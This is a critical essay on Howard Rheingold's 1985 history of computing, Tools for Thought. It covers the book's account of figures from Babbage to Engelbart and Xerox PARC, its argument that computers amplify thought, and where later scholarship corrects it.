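# Howard Rheingold's Tools for Thought (1985): argument, writing and reception

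## The book, its author and its structure

*Tools for Thought* is a popular history of computing by the American writer Howard Rheingold, published by Simon & Schuster in 1985. It is about the few people who wanted computers to help humans think and communicate when nearly everyone else in the field saw them as calculating machines. Rheingold follows these people from Victorian London to the California laboratories of the early 1980s, then tries to predict how their work will change ordinary life in the 1990s. He calls the machine they had in mind a "mind amplifier", a computer that extends a person's thinking, imagination or communication.

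### Origin and editions

In the early 1980s, reporters were going to Silicon Valley for stories about teenagers who had started industries in their garages. In a preface to the web text of the book, Rheingold says that these were good stories but that the reporters missed the real one. He had come across Xerox PARC, the Palo Alto Research Center, whose staff had their own personal computers by 1974, and Doug Engelbart, an engineer who had been designing computer systems for human problem-solving since 1951. He concluded that the idea of the personal computer "did not spring full-blown from the mind ...", and worked backwards from PARC to find its origins. He calls the result "retrospective futurism", a book from the early 1980s about what the mid-1990s would be like. He wrote the preface knowing how the 1990s had gone, so hindsight may have shaped its neat account of his motives.

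How close Rheingold was to PARC matters for judging what he reports about it. In the preface he mentions the discovery but no post or contract. Biographical notes generally say that he worked there and wrote about its early personal computers, but they are vague about the terms. One can safely say little more than that he was a writer with some working connection to PARC. His acknowledgements are more informative. Among the people without whom he could not have written the book, he lists Engelbart, Bob Taylor (who recruited many of the researchers in this story), Avron Barr, Brenda Laurel and David Rodman, all of whom also appear in it. Readers can therefore expect him to have had good access to these people and to be sympathetic to them.

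The first edition went out of print and the rights reverted to Rheingold, who put the text on the web under a notice that ends "Feel free." In April 2000 MIT Press published a revised edition with a new subtitle, *The History and Future of Mind-Expanding Technology*. A revised chapter draws on 1999 interviews with Engelbart, Taylor, Laurel, Barr and the PARC software designer Alan Kay. Catalogues differ on the original subtitle. Some give *The People and Ideas Behind the Next Computer Revolution*, while others have "of" instead of "behind". Some also list a 1986 printing. The notice on the web text gives only the year 1985 and no subtitle, so it doesn't resolve either point.

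### The patriarchs

Rheingold groups the people he profiles into three generations. The patriarchs founded computation, the pioneers made computers interactive, and the infonauts are younger people exploring what to do with interactive computers. After an introductory chapter, chapters two to six cover the patriarchs, seven to eleven the pioneers, and the last three the infonauts.

Rheingold's history begins with Charles Babbage, who was tired of finding errors in mathematical tables that clergymen had worked out by hand. In 1822 he demonstrated a small machine that calculated such values from successive differences. His Analytical Engine, conceived in 1833 and never finished, was much more ambitious. Its "mill" was to do arithmetic, and its "store" was to hold up to a thousand fifty-digit numbers. Punched cards, borrowed from the Jacquard loom, would control the mill, so the machine could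 do a different calculation with a new set of cards. Ada Lovelace translated an account of the engine from French and added notes more than twice as long as the original. The same chapter covers George Boole, a self-taught schoolteacher who turned logic into an algebra with only two quantities, 1 and 0. It closes with Herman Hollerith, whose punched-card counting system for the 1890 census grew into the business that became IBM.

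Chapter three, on Alan Turing, has some of the best explanation in the book. Turing's 1936 paper described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, according to a table of instructions. Rheingold prints a table of eight instructions for doubling a number, written as a row of Xs on a tape otherwise full of Os. The machine erases the first X, moves right past the rest of the row and one blank square, writes two new Xs, and goes back for the next X in the old row. When none remains, it has no instruction to follow and stops. Doubling two Xs to four takes twenty-six steps, none of which involves arithmetic.

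Turing then wrote the table itself in Xs and Os and put it on the tape next to the data. A machine that can read such tables can imitate any other machine of the kind. Rheingold relies on the idea of this universal machine throughout the book. If a computer can become any machine a person can describe, its future depends mostly on what people think of asking it to do.

John von Neumann applies the idea to hardware. The US Army had paid for ENIAC, an electronic calculator with more than 17,000 vacuum tubes, to produce firing tables for artillery. ENIAC cut a twenty-hour calculation to under thirty seconds, but setting it up for a different problem could take days because the operators had to reconfigure a huge switchboard. A June 1945 report under von Neumann's name proposed keeping the instructions in the same memory as the numbers, so that the machine could fetch its own program, and even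 change it, without operators resetting switches.

Rheingold introduces Norbert Wiener through the problem of aiming antiaircraft guns. A gunner has to aim where a fast aeroplane will be, and radar readings alone don't supply that position. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow noticed that people solve a similar problem whenever they reach for a pencil, using their eyes to judge how far the hand still has to go and their muscles to correct its movement. This is feedback, the return of part of a system's output as new input. Wiener made it the centre of cybernetics, a general science of control and communication in animals and machines.

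Rheingold draws on two discoveries by Claude Shannon. In his 1937 master's thesis, Shannon showed that Boole's algebra describes circuits of relays, which are switches with two positions, so engineers could build logical operations from these circuits. In 1948 he gave information a unit of measure, the bit. One yes-or-no answer is one bit, and picking out one of *n* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *n* bits. Rheingold explains this with a guessing game. Five yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2⁵ = 32 possibilities, and English sentences need only about thirty symbols, so five well-chosen questions will always find the right symbol.

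### The pioneers and the infonauts

The subject changes in chapter seven from what a computer is to how a person gets to use one. In the 1950s, people used computers through batch processing. They punched their program and data onto cards, handed the boxes to the one specialist with access to the machine, and came back for a printout hours or days later. This suited a payroll but was hopeless for anyone who wanted to try an idea, look at the result and try again.

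The first solution was time-sharing, in which one computer switches among many users so quickly that each can type a command and see the response as if no one else were using it. Most of the money came from ARPA, the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US Defense Department created after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. ARPA's administrators dealt with researchers directly and skipped the usual anonymous peer review. J. C. R. Licklider, an MIT psychologist who wanted a computer as a partner in his own research, took over its computing office in October 1962. He began with thirteen research groups, and by Rheingold's account ARPA gave them budgets thirty or forty times what such researchers were used to. Rheingold is open about the work's military origins, noting that the first users to see information on display screens were the operators of an air-defence system.

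Chapter eight is unlike the others. It centers on David Rodman, who at ten opened an unlocked door at MIT and found the programmers of Project MAC, a laboratory for time-sharing and artificial intelligence. They let him stay. Rheingold met him two decades later at a trade fair in Las Vegas, when Rodman was president of a company that sold his database software. The chapter is a lively report on the first people to call themselves hackers, but much of it relies on Rodman's memory, and the dates conflict. Rheingold places the MIT scene in 1960, with MAC already there and the game Spacewar on the screen. But he also says that Licklider set up MAC with ARPA funds, and Licklider did not join ARPA until late 1962. Spacewar dates from about the same time. Rodman probably first visited later than he remembered, or combined several visits in his memory.

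The next three chapters cover Engelbart, then Taylor and the computer network ARPAnet, then Kay. Rheingold then turns to the infonauts. Brenda Laurel is an artist who wants a program with the knowledge of playwrights, composers and animators. It could surround people with a simulated world in which they learn what it is like to fly a spaceship or be a blue whale. Avron Barr builds expert systems, programs that hold knowledge gathered from human specialists. By 1985 geologists were using such systems commercially to find mineral deposits, and physicians were trying them out for diagnosis. Rheingold reports the psychologists' objection that such narrow expertise is far from the general knowledge of the world that every person has. Barr himself hoped for an expert assistant that would help people agree with one another.

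The last chapter covers Ted Nelson, who self-published the manifesto *Computer Lib*, and what Rheingold calls network culture. Nelson intended his project Xanadu to be a new publishing medium and a world library under continuous revision. Rheingold remarks that it "threatens to become the world's longest software project", and he declines to decide whether Nelson is a prophet or a "persistent crackpot". The network culture was found on bulletin boards, computers that people dialled into by telephone to leave each other messages. Rheingold took part in these and later wrote a book on the subject, *The Virtual Community*. The infonaut chapters offer a different kind of evidence from the earlier ones. Shannon's theorems had been in use for decades, whereas Laurel, Barr and Nelson mostly describe things they hope to build.

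Rheingold groups people into generations of patriarchs, pioneers and infonauts more by their role in the story than by their age. He introduces the patriarchs as figures who "lived and died centuries or decades ago", but Shannon, a patriarch, was alive in 1985 and was a year younger than Licklider, a pioneer. Nelson, an infonaut, is three years older than Kay, a pioneer.

### How continuous is the chain?

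This order makes Rheingold's argument much more persuasive. By the time Licklider appears, readers have spent five chapters with brilliant, odd people, often working alone, whom their contemporaries ignored and later events proved right. Engelbart and Nelson seem to fit the same pattern, so it feels natural to expect that events will prove them right too. But Rheingold chose the patriarchs because their ideas ended up in computers. His selection leaves out the many stubborn eccentrics whose ideas came to nothing, and because there were so many of them, being ignored is only weak evidence that someone is ahead of their time.

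The "continuous chain of thought" that Rheingold describes in chapter one holds up well from about 1930 onwards. In some of its links, an idea did pass from one person to the next, and he documents how. Shannon took up Boole's algebra. Turing used his machine to answer a question that David Hilbert and von Neumann had posed, whether a definite method could decide what is provable in mathematics. Turing and von Neumann knew each other at Princeton before the war. Von Neumann's 1945 report used a notation that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who were in Wiener's circle, had devised for networks of nerve cells.

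Rheingold includes Babbage and Lovelace but concedes that the Analytical Engine had "remarkably little effect on the later thinkers who created modern computers". He connects Babbage to Licklider by resemblance: each had tedious work to do, wanted a machine to do it, and became more interested in the machine than in the work. The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't show that one influenced the other. Rheingold writes of "what we can now see as a continuous chain of thought", and the word "now" matters because he drew some of the links himself, in hindsight.

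### Two disputed credits

Rheingold calls Lovelace "history's first programmer" and credits her with the loop, the subroutine and the conditional jump, which lets a program take a different path if some condition holds. But he writes in the same chapter that Babbage had already worked out how to put step-by-step instructions for complicated calculations onto cards. Allan Bromley, the historian who studied Babbage's engine drawings most closely, concluded in 1990 that Babbage had prepared all but one of the programs in Lovelace's notes years before she published them in 1843, and the remaining one for her. Babbage gives her more credit in his memoir, which Rheingold quotes on other matters. He recalls offering to do the algebra for the most elaborate example, a calculation of the Bernoulli numbers, and says that Lovelace sent it back after finding a serious mistake.

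Later scholarship has raised Ada Lovelace's standing as a mathematician but has not restored her title of first programmer. Christopher Hollings, Ursula Martin and Adrian Rice, who studied her correspondence with her tutor Augustus De Morgan, found a capable and inquisitive student. Doron Swade, who led the construction of a Babbage engine at London's Science Museum, thinks her originality lay in seeing that such a machine could work on symbols that stand for things other than quantities. Swade's view seems the fairest. She published the first substantial programs but probably did not write the first ones. Her insight about symbols supports Rheingold's argument better than the title does, and he quotes the relevant passage at length.

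The claim about von Neumann is weaker. Rheingold calls him "the software genius who invented the first electronic digital computer" in chapter one, but chapter four contains evidence against this. John Mauchly, a physicist who wanted to analyse weather records, and the young engineer J. Presper Eckert designed ENIAC, and the Army agreed to pay for it in April 1943. Von Neumann first heard of it in the summer of 1944, from Lieutenant Herman Goldstine on a railway platform. Rheingold also notes that the press often called von Neumann the sole inventor of the stored program, and that von Neumann never claimed to be.

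Mauchly and Eckert may not have been first either. In 1973 a US court ruled that John Atanasoff, a physicist in Iowa, had invented the electronic digital computer, and that ENIAC relied on ideas Mauchly had picked up during a five-day visit in June 1941. Rheingold reports the ruling fairly, adding that nothing in Atanasoff's $6,500 prototype approached the scale of ENIAC. *ENIAC in Action* (2016) by Thomas Haigh, Mark Priestley and Crispin Rope, the standard modern study, also treats the machine as Eckert and Mauchly's project and von Neumann as a consultant who arrived late but greatly influenced what came next. It is still disputed how much of the 1945 report was von Neumann's own thinking. On that point Rheingold relies mainly on Goldstine, who sided with von Neumann in the quarrel, and Rheingold acknowledges that Goldstine is partial. The sentence in chapter one is therefore wrong, though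 the account in chapter four is sound.

The early chapters contain other errors. Rheingold says the Bletchley Park codebreakers used Colossus against the Enigma cipher, but its target was a different German system, the Lorenz teleprinter cipher. He dates Licklider's *Libraries of the Future* to 1959, six years before it was published. The machine on which Lovelace supposedly worked out her racing bets is a partial Analytical Engine in chapter one but a model of the earlier Difference Engine in chapter two.

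## The argument that computers amplify thought

Rheingold tells this history to support his prediction that when hundreds of millions of people have computers that help them think, thinking will change at least as much as it did after printing, when much of Europe learned to read. He makes most of the argument in chapter one, starting from the idea, drawn from Turing's universal machine, that only people's imagination limits what a computer can become. By his count, only a handful of people in 1950 imagined using computers for anything beyond mathematical calculation. They suspected that a more responsive computer could help people build models, choose between alternatives and find patterns in information, and that people might also communicate through it.

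The first step is too quick, because a universal machine can imitate only what someone has described to it completely, and describing a thing completely is much harder than imagining it. Chapter fourteen gives a good example. In the autumn of 1960 Ted Nelson, a graduate student at Harvard, took on a term project to write a program that would store his notes, let him rearrange his drafts and keep the earlier versions. Around the forty-thousandth line he realised how badly he had underestimated the job. "I mistook a clear view for a short distance," he told Rheingold twenty-three years later. Rheingold rightly treats this as an ordinary hazard of programming, but it also means that imagination isn't the only limit on what a computer can become.

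Rheingold's comparison of computers with printing is strong on unforeseen uses. He argues that books mattered because of the community of readers they made possible, and that those readers used print to spread ideas about chemistry and democracy that the first printers could not have foreseen. The comparison is weak on timing. He says that readers went from a privileged minority to a substantial part of Europe's population in less than a century. The historian David Cressy, who counted signatures and marks on English documents, found that about 70 per cent of men still could not sign their names in the 1640s, nearly two hundred years after Gutenberg. More people could read than could sign, but reading still spread slowly, and it took schools as well as cheap books. If computers are like printing, putting one in every home will not be enough.

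### How a tool could change thinking

Rheingold relies on Licklider and Engelbart to explain how a computer would improve anyone's thinking, since an analogy with printing doesn't explain this. The two men gave different answers.

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider tried to keep track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He published the results in 1960 in "Man-Computer Symbiosis", reprinted in the Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990). About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he had been choosing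 problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable.

If the 85 per cent figure is right, a machine that halved the preparation would cut a hundred hours of work to 57.5, so Licklider would get through about 1.7 times as much. A machine that did all the preparation instantly would leave only fifteen hours, so he would get through nearly seven times as much. He could also take on problems he had been avoiding. But he was the only subject, he admitted that the sampling was inadequate, and he hoped he wasn't typical. Rheingold repeats the caveat about sampling, but both he and Licklider go on to write about technical thinkers in general.

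Licklider called the partnership he wanted between people and computers "symbiosis", a term from biology. His example was the fig tree and an insect that pollinates it and feeds inside it, neither of which can live without the other. People would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers calculated, plotted and simulated. Licklider especially wanted computers to help while a person was still working out what the problem was. Batch processing could not provide this help because the programmer had to foresee every alternative before the program ran.

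Licklider's computer partner mostly gives a thinker more time, but Engelbart expected the thinking itself to change. He finished his framework in 1962 and published it the next year as *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963). It studies a person together with four kinds of help that a culture provides: artifacts, language, methods, and training in using the other three. Someone from a society without cars or libraries has the same basic abilities as a city-dweller, but he can't drive through traffic or request a book without the help that the city-dweller grew up with.

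Engelbart arranges a person's capabilities in a hierarchy, in which each process is made of smaller ones and is part of larger ones. His example is writing an office memo. A pencil stroke may be part of writing the memo, which may in turn be part of organising a committee. Writing the memo involves planning, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it, as well as deciding what to do and when.

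Engelbart described a better typewriter that Rheingold says we would now call a word processor, though it had no screen. It printed characters with invisible coding in the ink, and when the writer swept a pen-like reader along a printed line, the machine typed the line again. The writer could therefore reuse old passages in a new draft without retyping them by hand.

Engelbart starts near the bottom of the hierarchy, with the labour of putting words on paper, and traces the effects of a change there upwards. If a draft is easy to reorder, the writer can put thoughts down as they come and sort them out afterwards. She can then follow more complicated lines of thought, because untangling them no longer takes an afternoon of retyping. It becomes worth keeping special files that she draws on for her current work and adds to as she goes, and these files make more elaborate methods practical. Changes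 at higher levels also affect lower ones. A writer who keeps such files might, for instance, learn a quick way of labelling passages, a skill that would have been pointless before.

This is the book's best argument that computers amplify thought, though "amplifier" is a slightly misleading word. An amplifier only makes a signal bigger, whereas the writer in Engelbart's example ends up working differently. Engelbart accepted the phrase "intelligence amplification" only on the understanding that native intelligence stays the same while the whole system of person, tools and methods becomes more capable. Buying the machine without changing the methods will therefore produce little, and Rheingold reports Engelbart's complaint that the computer industry was doing just that. Offices were automating their typing and ignoring what faster typing made possible.

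Engelbart placed the computer at the end of a progression of four stages:

- In concept manipulation, people think without words or other symbols. Someone letting a door swing shut pictures a person behind him carrying hot coffee, and reaches back to hold it.
- In symbol manipulation, they let mental symbols stand for things. A shepherd remembers the number twenty-seven instead of the look of each sheep.
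- In manual external symbol manipulation, they put the symbols where they can see them, with a stick in the sand or a pencil on paper.
- In automated external symbol manipulation, a machine stores, moves and transforms the symbols at a person's command.

Rheingold's retelling changes this scheme by basing the second stage on speech and writing and the third on printing. Engelbart had explicitly set aside the role of speech and writing in cooperation between people, and his third stage is about working things out by hand. He also warned that the order was not necessarily historical. Rheingold's change makes Engelbart's framework seem to support the comparison with printing. In Engelbart's scheme the computer comes after the pencil, which helps one person work on an idea. A press carries finished ideas to many readers, and evidence that computers do one of these jobs well isn't evidence that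 they do the other.

The four stages rest on a hypothesis that the means people have for handling symbols outside their heads affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. Arabic numerals are a fair example in its favour, since long division is much harder with Roman ones. But Engelbart assumed the hypothesis "for the sake of discussion", called the framework tentative, and classed his paper with work that offers speculation and no significant experimental results. He proposed to test it by setting up a laboratory whose staff would build tools and use them in their own work, a method he called bootstrapping.

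The memo example is also open to reasonable doubt. In *Tools for Thought, Not Shortcuts for Thinking*, Krycho questions whether removing friction always helps, because writing by hand forces him to slow down and the slowness seems to be part of the benefit. The same could be true of Licklider's graphs, since some of the hours he counted as preparation may have taught him what to look for. Neither Engelbart nor Licklider had a way of measuring this. The answer probably varies with the task, since rewriting a muddled paragraph can teach far more than converting other people's units.

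### From one mind to many

By 1968 Licklider had moved from the single thinker to the group. In *The Computer as a Communication Device*, Licklider and Taylor (1968) give communication an unusual definition, in which people compare their mental models of a situation and bring them into some agreement. Two tape recorders that play to and record each other don't communicate in this sense. A mental model is rich and flexible, but only its owner can inspect it. It is also hard to study because it keeps changing, and it reflects its owner's hopes more than reason. Colleagues therefore argue more productively over a diagram that they can all see and alter. A computer could add calculation to the diagram, so that when someone changes an assumption everyone sees what follows.

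Licklider and Taylor's evidence was a project meeting that Engelbart organised at SRI. The participants sat round a square of tables with six television monitors in the middle. The monitors showed each speaker's outline, anyone could move a pointer on them with a mouse, and a speaker could call up the files behind any item in the outline. Licklider and Taylor both took part, and thought the group had done in two days what might normally have taken a week.

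Rheingold correctly calls this an estimate. Nobody ran the same meeting without the computer, and Taylor's office at ARPA was paying for Engelbart's research. The two days also leave out much of the work, because the project's members had been putting their material into the system from the beginning. Licklider and Taylor say that they could have communicated just as well from thousands of miles apart, but everyone was in the same room, so the meeting didn't test that. Rheingold also makes the system sound slightly more advanced than it was. He lists browsing a speaker's files during the talk among the things that made the meeting work, but the main text of the 1968 paper describes this as a feature of a future version. The meeting does show that a group could run a real review this way and come out enthusiastic.

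The trials of EIES, the Electronic Information Exchange System, were a more serious test. Murray Turoff, who had built a computer conferencing system for the US government during the wage-price freeze of 1971, developed EIES at the New Jersey Institute of Technology with money from the National Science Foundation. By July 1978 seven trials were under way, each with ten to fifty members of an established research community. Members could exchange messages, hold discussions with a permanent transcript and write papers together, and the system recorded its own use. The hypothesis was that this would make research communities more effective. Rheingold reports that the participants refused to give up the system when the experiment ended, but he doesn't say whether their communities became more effective.

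Starr Roxanne Hiltz, the sociologist who evaluated the trials, had already published her findings in *Online Communities* in 1984. Working largely from questionnaires and records of use, she found that some groups and individuals took to the system far more than others. This is good evidence about who adopts such a system, but much weaker evidence that it improves their research. The people who refused to leave were presumably the ones who liked it. In 1986 Hiltz, Kenneth Johnson and Turoff reported a controlled experiment in which small groups solved problems either face to face or by computer conference. The decisions were about equally good, but the face-to-face groups reached agreement more often. Licklider and Taylor had opened their paper by predicting that within a few years people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face. On this evidence, conferencing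 was no better than meeting in person, but it was a decent substitute when a meeting would require a flight.

### Machine intelligence and Weizenbaum's objection

In all these schemes a person does the important thinking. Rheingold says in chapter one that machines will not replace the human mind, "at least not in the foreseeable future". He considers the question of machine intelligence less important, for now, than learning to use the computer. He adds that many people fear computers because someone has told them, wrongly, that the machines are smarter than they are.

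Rheingold can't set the question aside completely, though. He expects jargon and lessons in "computer literacy" to disappear as programs grow more intelligent, so his amplifier already requires a machine that understands more of what its user wants. Licklider was franker, conceding that machines alone would probably do most of the thinking in the distant future and presenting symbiosis as the arrangement for the interim. An Air Force study group had estimated that the first militarily significant machine thinking would come in about 1980. From this Licklider reckoned on five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He even qualified the rule that people set the goals with "at least in the early years". Rheingold's thesis depends on the period of symbiosis lasting, but he gives no argument that it will.

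The strongest dissent in the book comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Between 1964 and 1966 he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. Shrager (2024) shows in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that he meant it as a platform for studying how people and machines converse, including how people misinterpret what they read. In its best-known version it imitated a psychotherapist who draws patients out by repeating their statements. If a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come here, the program returned the statement with the pronouns switched, without understanding what it meant.

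People confided in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program. Rheingold describes colleagues who knew how computers worked asking to be left alone with the program, and Weizenbaum's secretary got into the habit of talking to it. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby thought such programs might one day provide therapy, an idea Weizenbaum called "obscene". In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum concluded that there are tasks computers ought not to do, whether or not they can.

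Rheingold postpones this debate in chapter eight and gives it a few paragraphs near the end of the book. In his summary, computers embody the most machine-like part of human nature, yet people are handing them the management of civilisation. Weizenbaum feared the "tyranny of instrumental reasoning", the habit of asking how to reach a goal efficiently without asking whether the goal is worth having. He also denied that every human problem is computable. He was thinking of judgements that depend on having lived a human life, such as a judge's or a therapist's. His claim differs from Turing's proof that some mathematical questions have no general method of solution.

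Rheingold grants that computing's military origins make some suspicion of it healthy, but he argues that a technology built for ballistics can end up in everyone's hands. He compares it to the brain, which may have begun as an aid to throwing rocks and went on to produce *The Art of the Fugue*. In his view, a population with cheap, powerful computers and self-organising networks has a potential defence against any central technological tyranny. Nelson argues similarly in the same chapter that people who fear the computer as an instrument of dictatorship are thinking of a single large machine with many terminals.

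This only partly addresses the fear that a government or a company will use computers to control everyone else. Rheingold himself describes the commercial information services of his day as centrally controlled, and calls the people who run bulletin boards benevolent dictators. It also leaves most of Weizenbaum's objection unanswered, since nobody forced his secretary to confide in ELIZA. A person can hand over a judgement she ought to make herself as easily to her own computer as to the Pentagon's, and probably does so more often because her own is always there. Giving more people computers prevents a monopoly on instrumental reasoning, but it may also lead everyone to reason that way habitually.

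The reply also depends on nearly everyone having a computer, and Licklider wasn't sure that they would. In 1968 Licklider and Taylor asked whether being online would be "a privilege or a right", and warned that a network open only to a favoured few could widen the gap in intellectual opportunity. They put the cost of a link between Boston and Washington at about $16 an hour, though they expected computing to get much cheaper. When Rheingold interviewed him in 1983, Licklider still thought the important question was what proportion of the population would be able to join. Rheingold presents this as a worry that a small group with access to these tools might gain disproportionate power over everyone else, which would be the opposite of the defence against tyranny in chapter fourteen. The prices in the same chapter give this worry some support. The Source, one of the first public information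 services, charged $100 to join and between $7 and $22 an hour after that.

Rheingold ends the book by asking as many citizens as possible, not only experts, to help decide which tasks people should entrust to machines and which they should keep. This concedes more to Weizenbaum than the earlier reply did, because it accepts that some tasks may be wrong to hand over even if the machine can do them. Rheingold wants the decisions made soon, while the technology is young, but he doesn't propose a way for citizens to make them. He was still looking for one in 1998, when he wrote in an essay that we have no good method for deciding how to apply our technologies, or when to leave them alone. The blog post *thinking about thinking about* (2012) reprints the essay.

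## The reporting from SRI and Xerox PARC

In chapters nine to eleven, Rheingold reports on two California laboratories where people had been working for years with the kind of computer he wanted everyone to have. He gets a builder to tell his life as a series of decisions, pausing to explain the machinery when necessary. Engelbart remembers the Red Cross library on stilts in the Philippines where, in 1945, he read Vannevar Bush's article about the memex, an imagined machine for extending a person's memory. He remembers driving to work one Monday in 1950, newly engaged, and realising that he had achieved all three of his goals in life. Some years later he accepted an offer from Hewlett-Packard, stopped at a phone booth on the way home to check that the company planned to go into computers, and withdrew when he heard that it didn't.

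The best scene is in Taylor's office at PARC in 1983. While Taylor talks to Rheingold, he exchanges messages with colleagues on an Alto, a computer with a tall, sharp screen on which "windows" overlap like sheets of paper. He moves an arrow on the screen by sliding a mouse around the desk. Apple would introduce the public to all this with the Macintosh a year later, but Taylor's group had been using it since 1974, and he finds nothing remarkable in it.

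Rheingold mentions in chapter twelve, "Brenda and the Future Squad", that meeting Alan Kay led him to several people who worked for Kay. He otherwise relies on published papers. He quotes none of the managers at SRI and Xerox whose decisions he criticises.

### Engelbart's laboratory at SRI

By Rheingold's account, Taylor told SRI in 1964 that ARPA would provide a million dollars for a time-sharing computer and then about half a million a year for Engelbart's research. SRI's managers were surprised, since they had not thought of Engelbart as their best hope for a large contract. But in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert (Bob) W. Taylor* (2008), Taylor says he joined ARPA in 1965, so Rheingold has either the year or the messenger wrong. Before joining ARPA, Taylor had funded Engelbart from NASA, which paid for the work that produced the mouse, and Licklider had given Engelbart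 some ARPA money too.

The money paid for ARC, the Augmentation Research Center, where about a dozen people sat at display terminals in a room like a small amphitheatre. Their software, NLS (the oN-Line System), let a user call up a whole document, or only the first line of each paragraph, and then open any part in full. She pointed with a mouse in her right hand and gave commands with her left on a device with five keys, which she could press singly or together to send thirty-one different signals. She could move or delete a passage, or jump from a citation straight to the text it referred to.

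NLS also had a Journal, a permanent shared record in which the staff filed notes, comments and designs. Anyone could look up how a feature had come to work as it did. The staff practiced bootstrapping by writing the NLS manuals in NLS and using it to plan the next version.

On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the system at a computer conference in San Francisco. ARC had seventeen people by then. Engelbart sat alone on the stage in a headset while Bill English, his chief engineer, directed about a dozen helpers behind the scenes. A microwave link connected his console to the computer in Menlo Park. The screen above him showed his display, his hands and face, and colleagues at the laboratory. He worked on several documents, including the outline of his talk. At the end the audience stood and applauded. Rheingold describes the demonstration as a test flight through "information space",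 and he gets so carried away that for several paragraphs it is hard to tell what Engelbart is doing.

The demonstration did excite people, though. In *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, Bardini and Friedewald (2002) quote Charles Irby, who later worked for Engelbart, saying that it sent chills down his spine. They also show that the tools for group work were less finished than Rheingold suggests. Rheingold dates the Journal's development from 1965 or 1966, but they found that the staff first had the idea in 1966 and started building it in 1969. That year Engelbart's student David A. Evans complained in his dissertation that NLS was just a "highly developed monologue support system".

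### Why ARC came apart

One reason Rheingold gives is fatigue. Engelbart wanted a system that would outgrow itself every six to eight months, and each time it did, the staff had to learn new tools, new methods and sometimes new jobs. Bootstrapping makes this worse than an ordinary change of software, because the people relearning the tools are also building them.

ARC brought in a psychologist, James Fadiman, as an observer and part-time therapist. He noticed that most people resisted learning the system and, once they had adopted it, resisted just as strongly when asked to give it up, as the EIES users later did. This may explain why ARC's staff wore out, since they had to give up one system and adopt another with every new version. But people also get attached to bad tools they have worked to master, so the resistance to giving up NLS isn't evidence that it was good.

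The staff also disagreed about the laboratory's purpose. Some wanted to advance computing, while others saw augmentation as part of the counterculture. Rumours of drug use alarmed SRI, whose clients included the Defense Department. In the early 1970s several of Engelbart's first recruits left for PARC. They wanted to give each person a computer, while Engelbart was still committed to large shared machines and to users willing to learn a difficult system. ARPA stopped funding the laboratory in 1975, and the staff fell from thirty-five to a dozen and finally to Engelbart alone. In 1977 SRI sold NLS to Tymshare, a computer-services company, which renamed it Augment. Engelbart went with it.

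Bardini and Friedewald date the end of ARPA's funding to 1974. They had a much better source than Rheingold, the memos that ARC's staff had filed in the Journal. These support most of his reasons but add a major one that he misses, the Network Information Center. Engelbart had volunteered ARC in April 1967 to run this reference service for the ARPAnet. His staff disliked the idea from the start, though Rheingold treats it as a sign of the laboratory's growing importance. Engelbart hoped that the network's users would take up NLS, but most of them just wanted a library, and simpler mail programs soon met their need for messaging.

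In January 1972 Richard Watson, one of ARC's managers, wrote that people at a network meeting in Illinois regarded ARC and its information centre as "somewhat of a joke". In October 1973 he admitted that the centre had sometimes misjudged what users needed because it had to see everything in terms of NLS. Rheingold knows Watson mainly as co-author, with Engelbart and James Norton, of a confident 1973 paper about the offices of the future, which contains no hint of the problems described in his memos.

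The memos also contain criticism of Engelbart. In January 1972 he divided the staff into four discussion groups and made them meet for at least two hours a week. Members of one group complained that he developed ideas alone and then surprised everyone with them. Later that year some of the staff took up Erhard Seminars Training, or est, a punishing self-improvement course, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee. Donald Wallace, a staff member, said afterwards that Engelbart got the credit for things that many people had built. Rheingold is kind to Engelbart, his main source, and passes over most of this with a mention of "new-age" experiments and a remark that Engelbart was perhaps not an ideal manager.

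The historians' account is weakest on the est episode. The Journal has little on how the episode ended, so Bardini and Friedewald rely on a fictionalised memoir that Jacques Vallée published in 1982. They interpret it using René Girard's theory of how crowds choose scapegoats. Bernstein (2024), reviewing Bardini's earlier book on Engelbart, is uneasy about its use of a novel with real people in disguise, though he notes that the electronic records support it. Vallée stood by his story in a later interview, but the memos are more trustworthy.

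### A computer each, and a network between them

Taylor had noticed that wherever researchers shared a computer, a community formed around it, and in 1966, at ARPA, he set out to connect these communities. Rheingold says that Licklider's phrase "an intergalactic network" inspired Taylor. Taylor told the Computer History Museum that he and Licklider never discussed it, and that he had taken the phrase to mean a network of researchers. He gave a more practical reason, that he had a separate terminal for each system and it was silly to have to change seats to use a different computer.

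The computers were incompatible, so Wesley Clark, a computer designer, suggested putting a small, standard machine at each site to handle the traffic between them. The large computers would then not have to communicate directly. The small machines passed messages in packets, each carrying its own address, and no central computer had to direct them. Rheingold explains this well but says that packet switching was a product of the ARPAnet project. Taylor credits Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain, who had each thought of it earlier.

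By the early 1970s Taylor was at PARC with many of the researchers he had funded. They each wanted their own computer because a shared one slows down as more people use it, so for years they had done their serious work at night. They also wanted detailed pictures on the screen, since people take in so much through their eyes, and this needed more computing power than anyone had given to a single user. But they didn't want to lose the shared files and messages they had grown used to, so they also needed a network.

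In Rheingold's version they all agreed on this from the start, but Taylor gave the Computer History Museum a different account. He had been asking for a computer designed around a display, and he says Butler Lampson and Chuck Thacker, who became the Alto's principal designers, took a couple of years to understand what he meant. The group's first big project was another time-sharing computer, MAXC, a copy of a machine made by DEC. They built it to avoid using a computer from Xerox's own subsidiary, which PARC's director wanted them to use but they thought was inferior. The suppliers they found for MAXC later helped them build the first Alto in four months.

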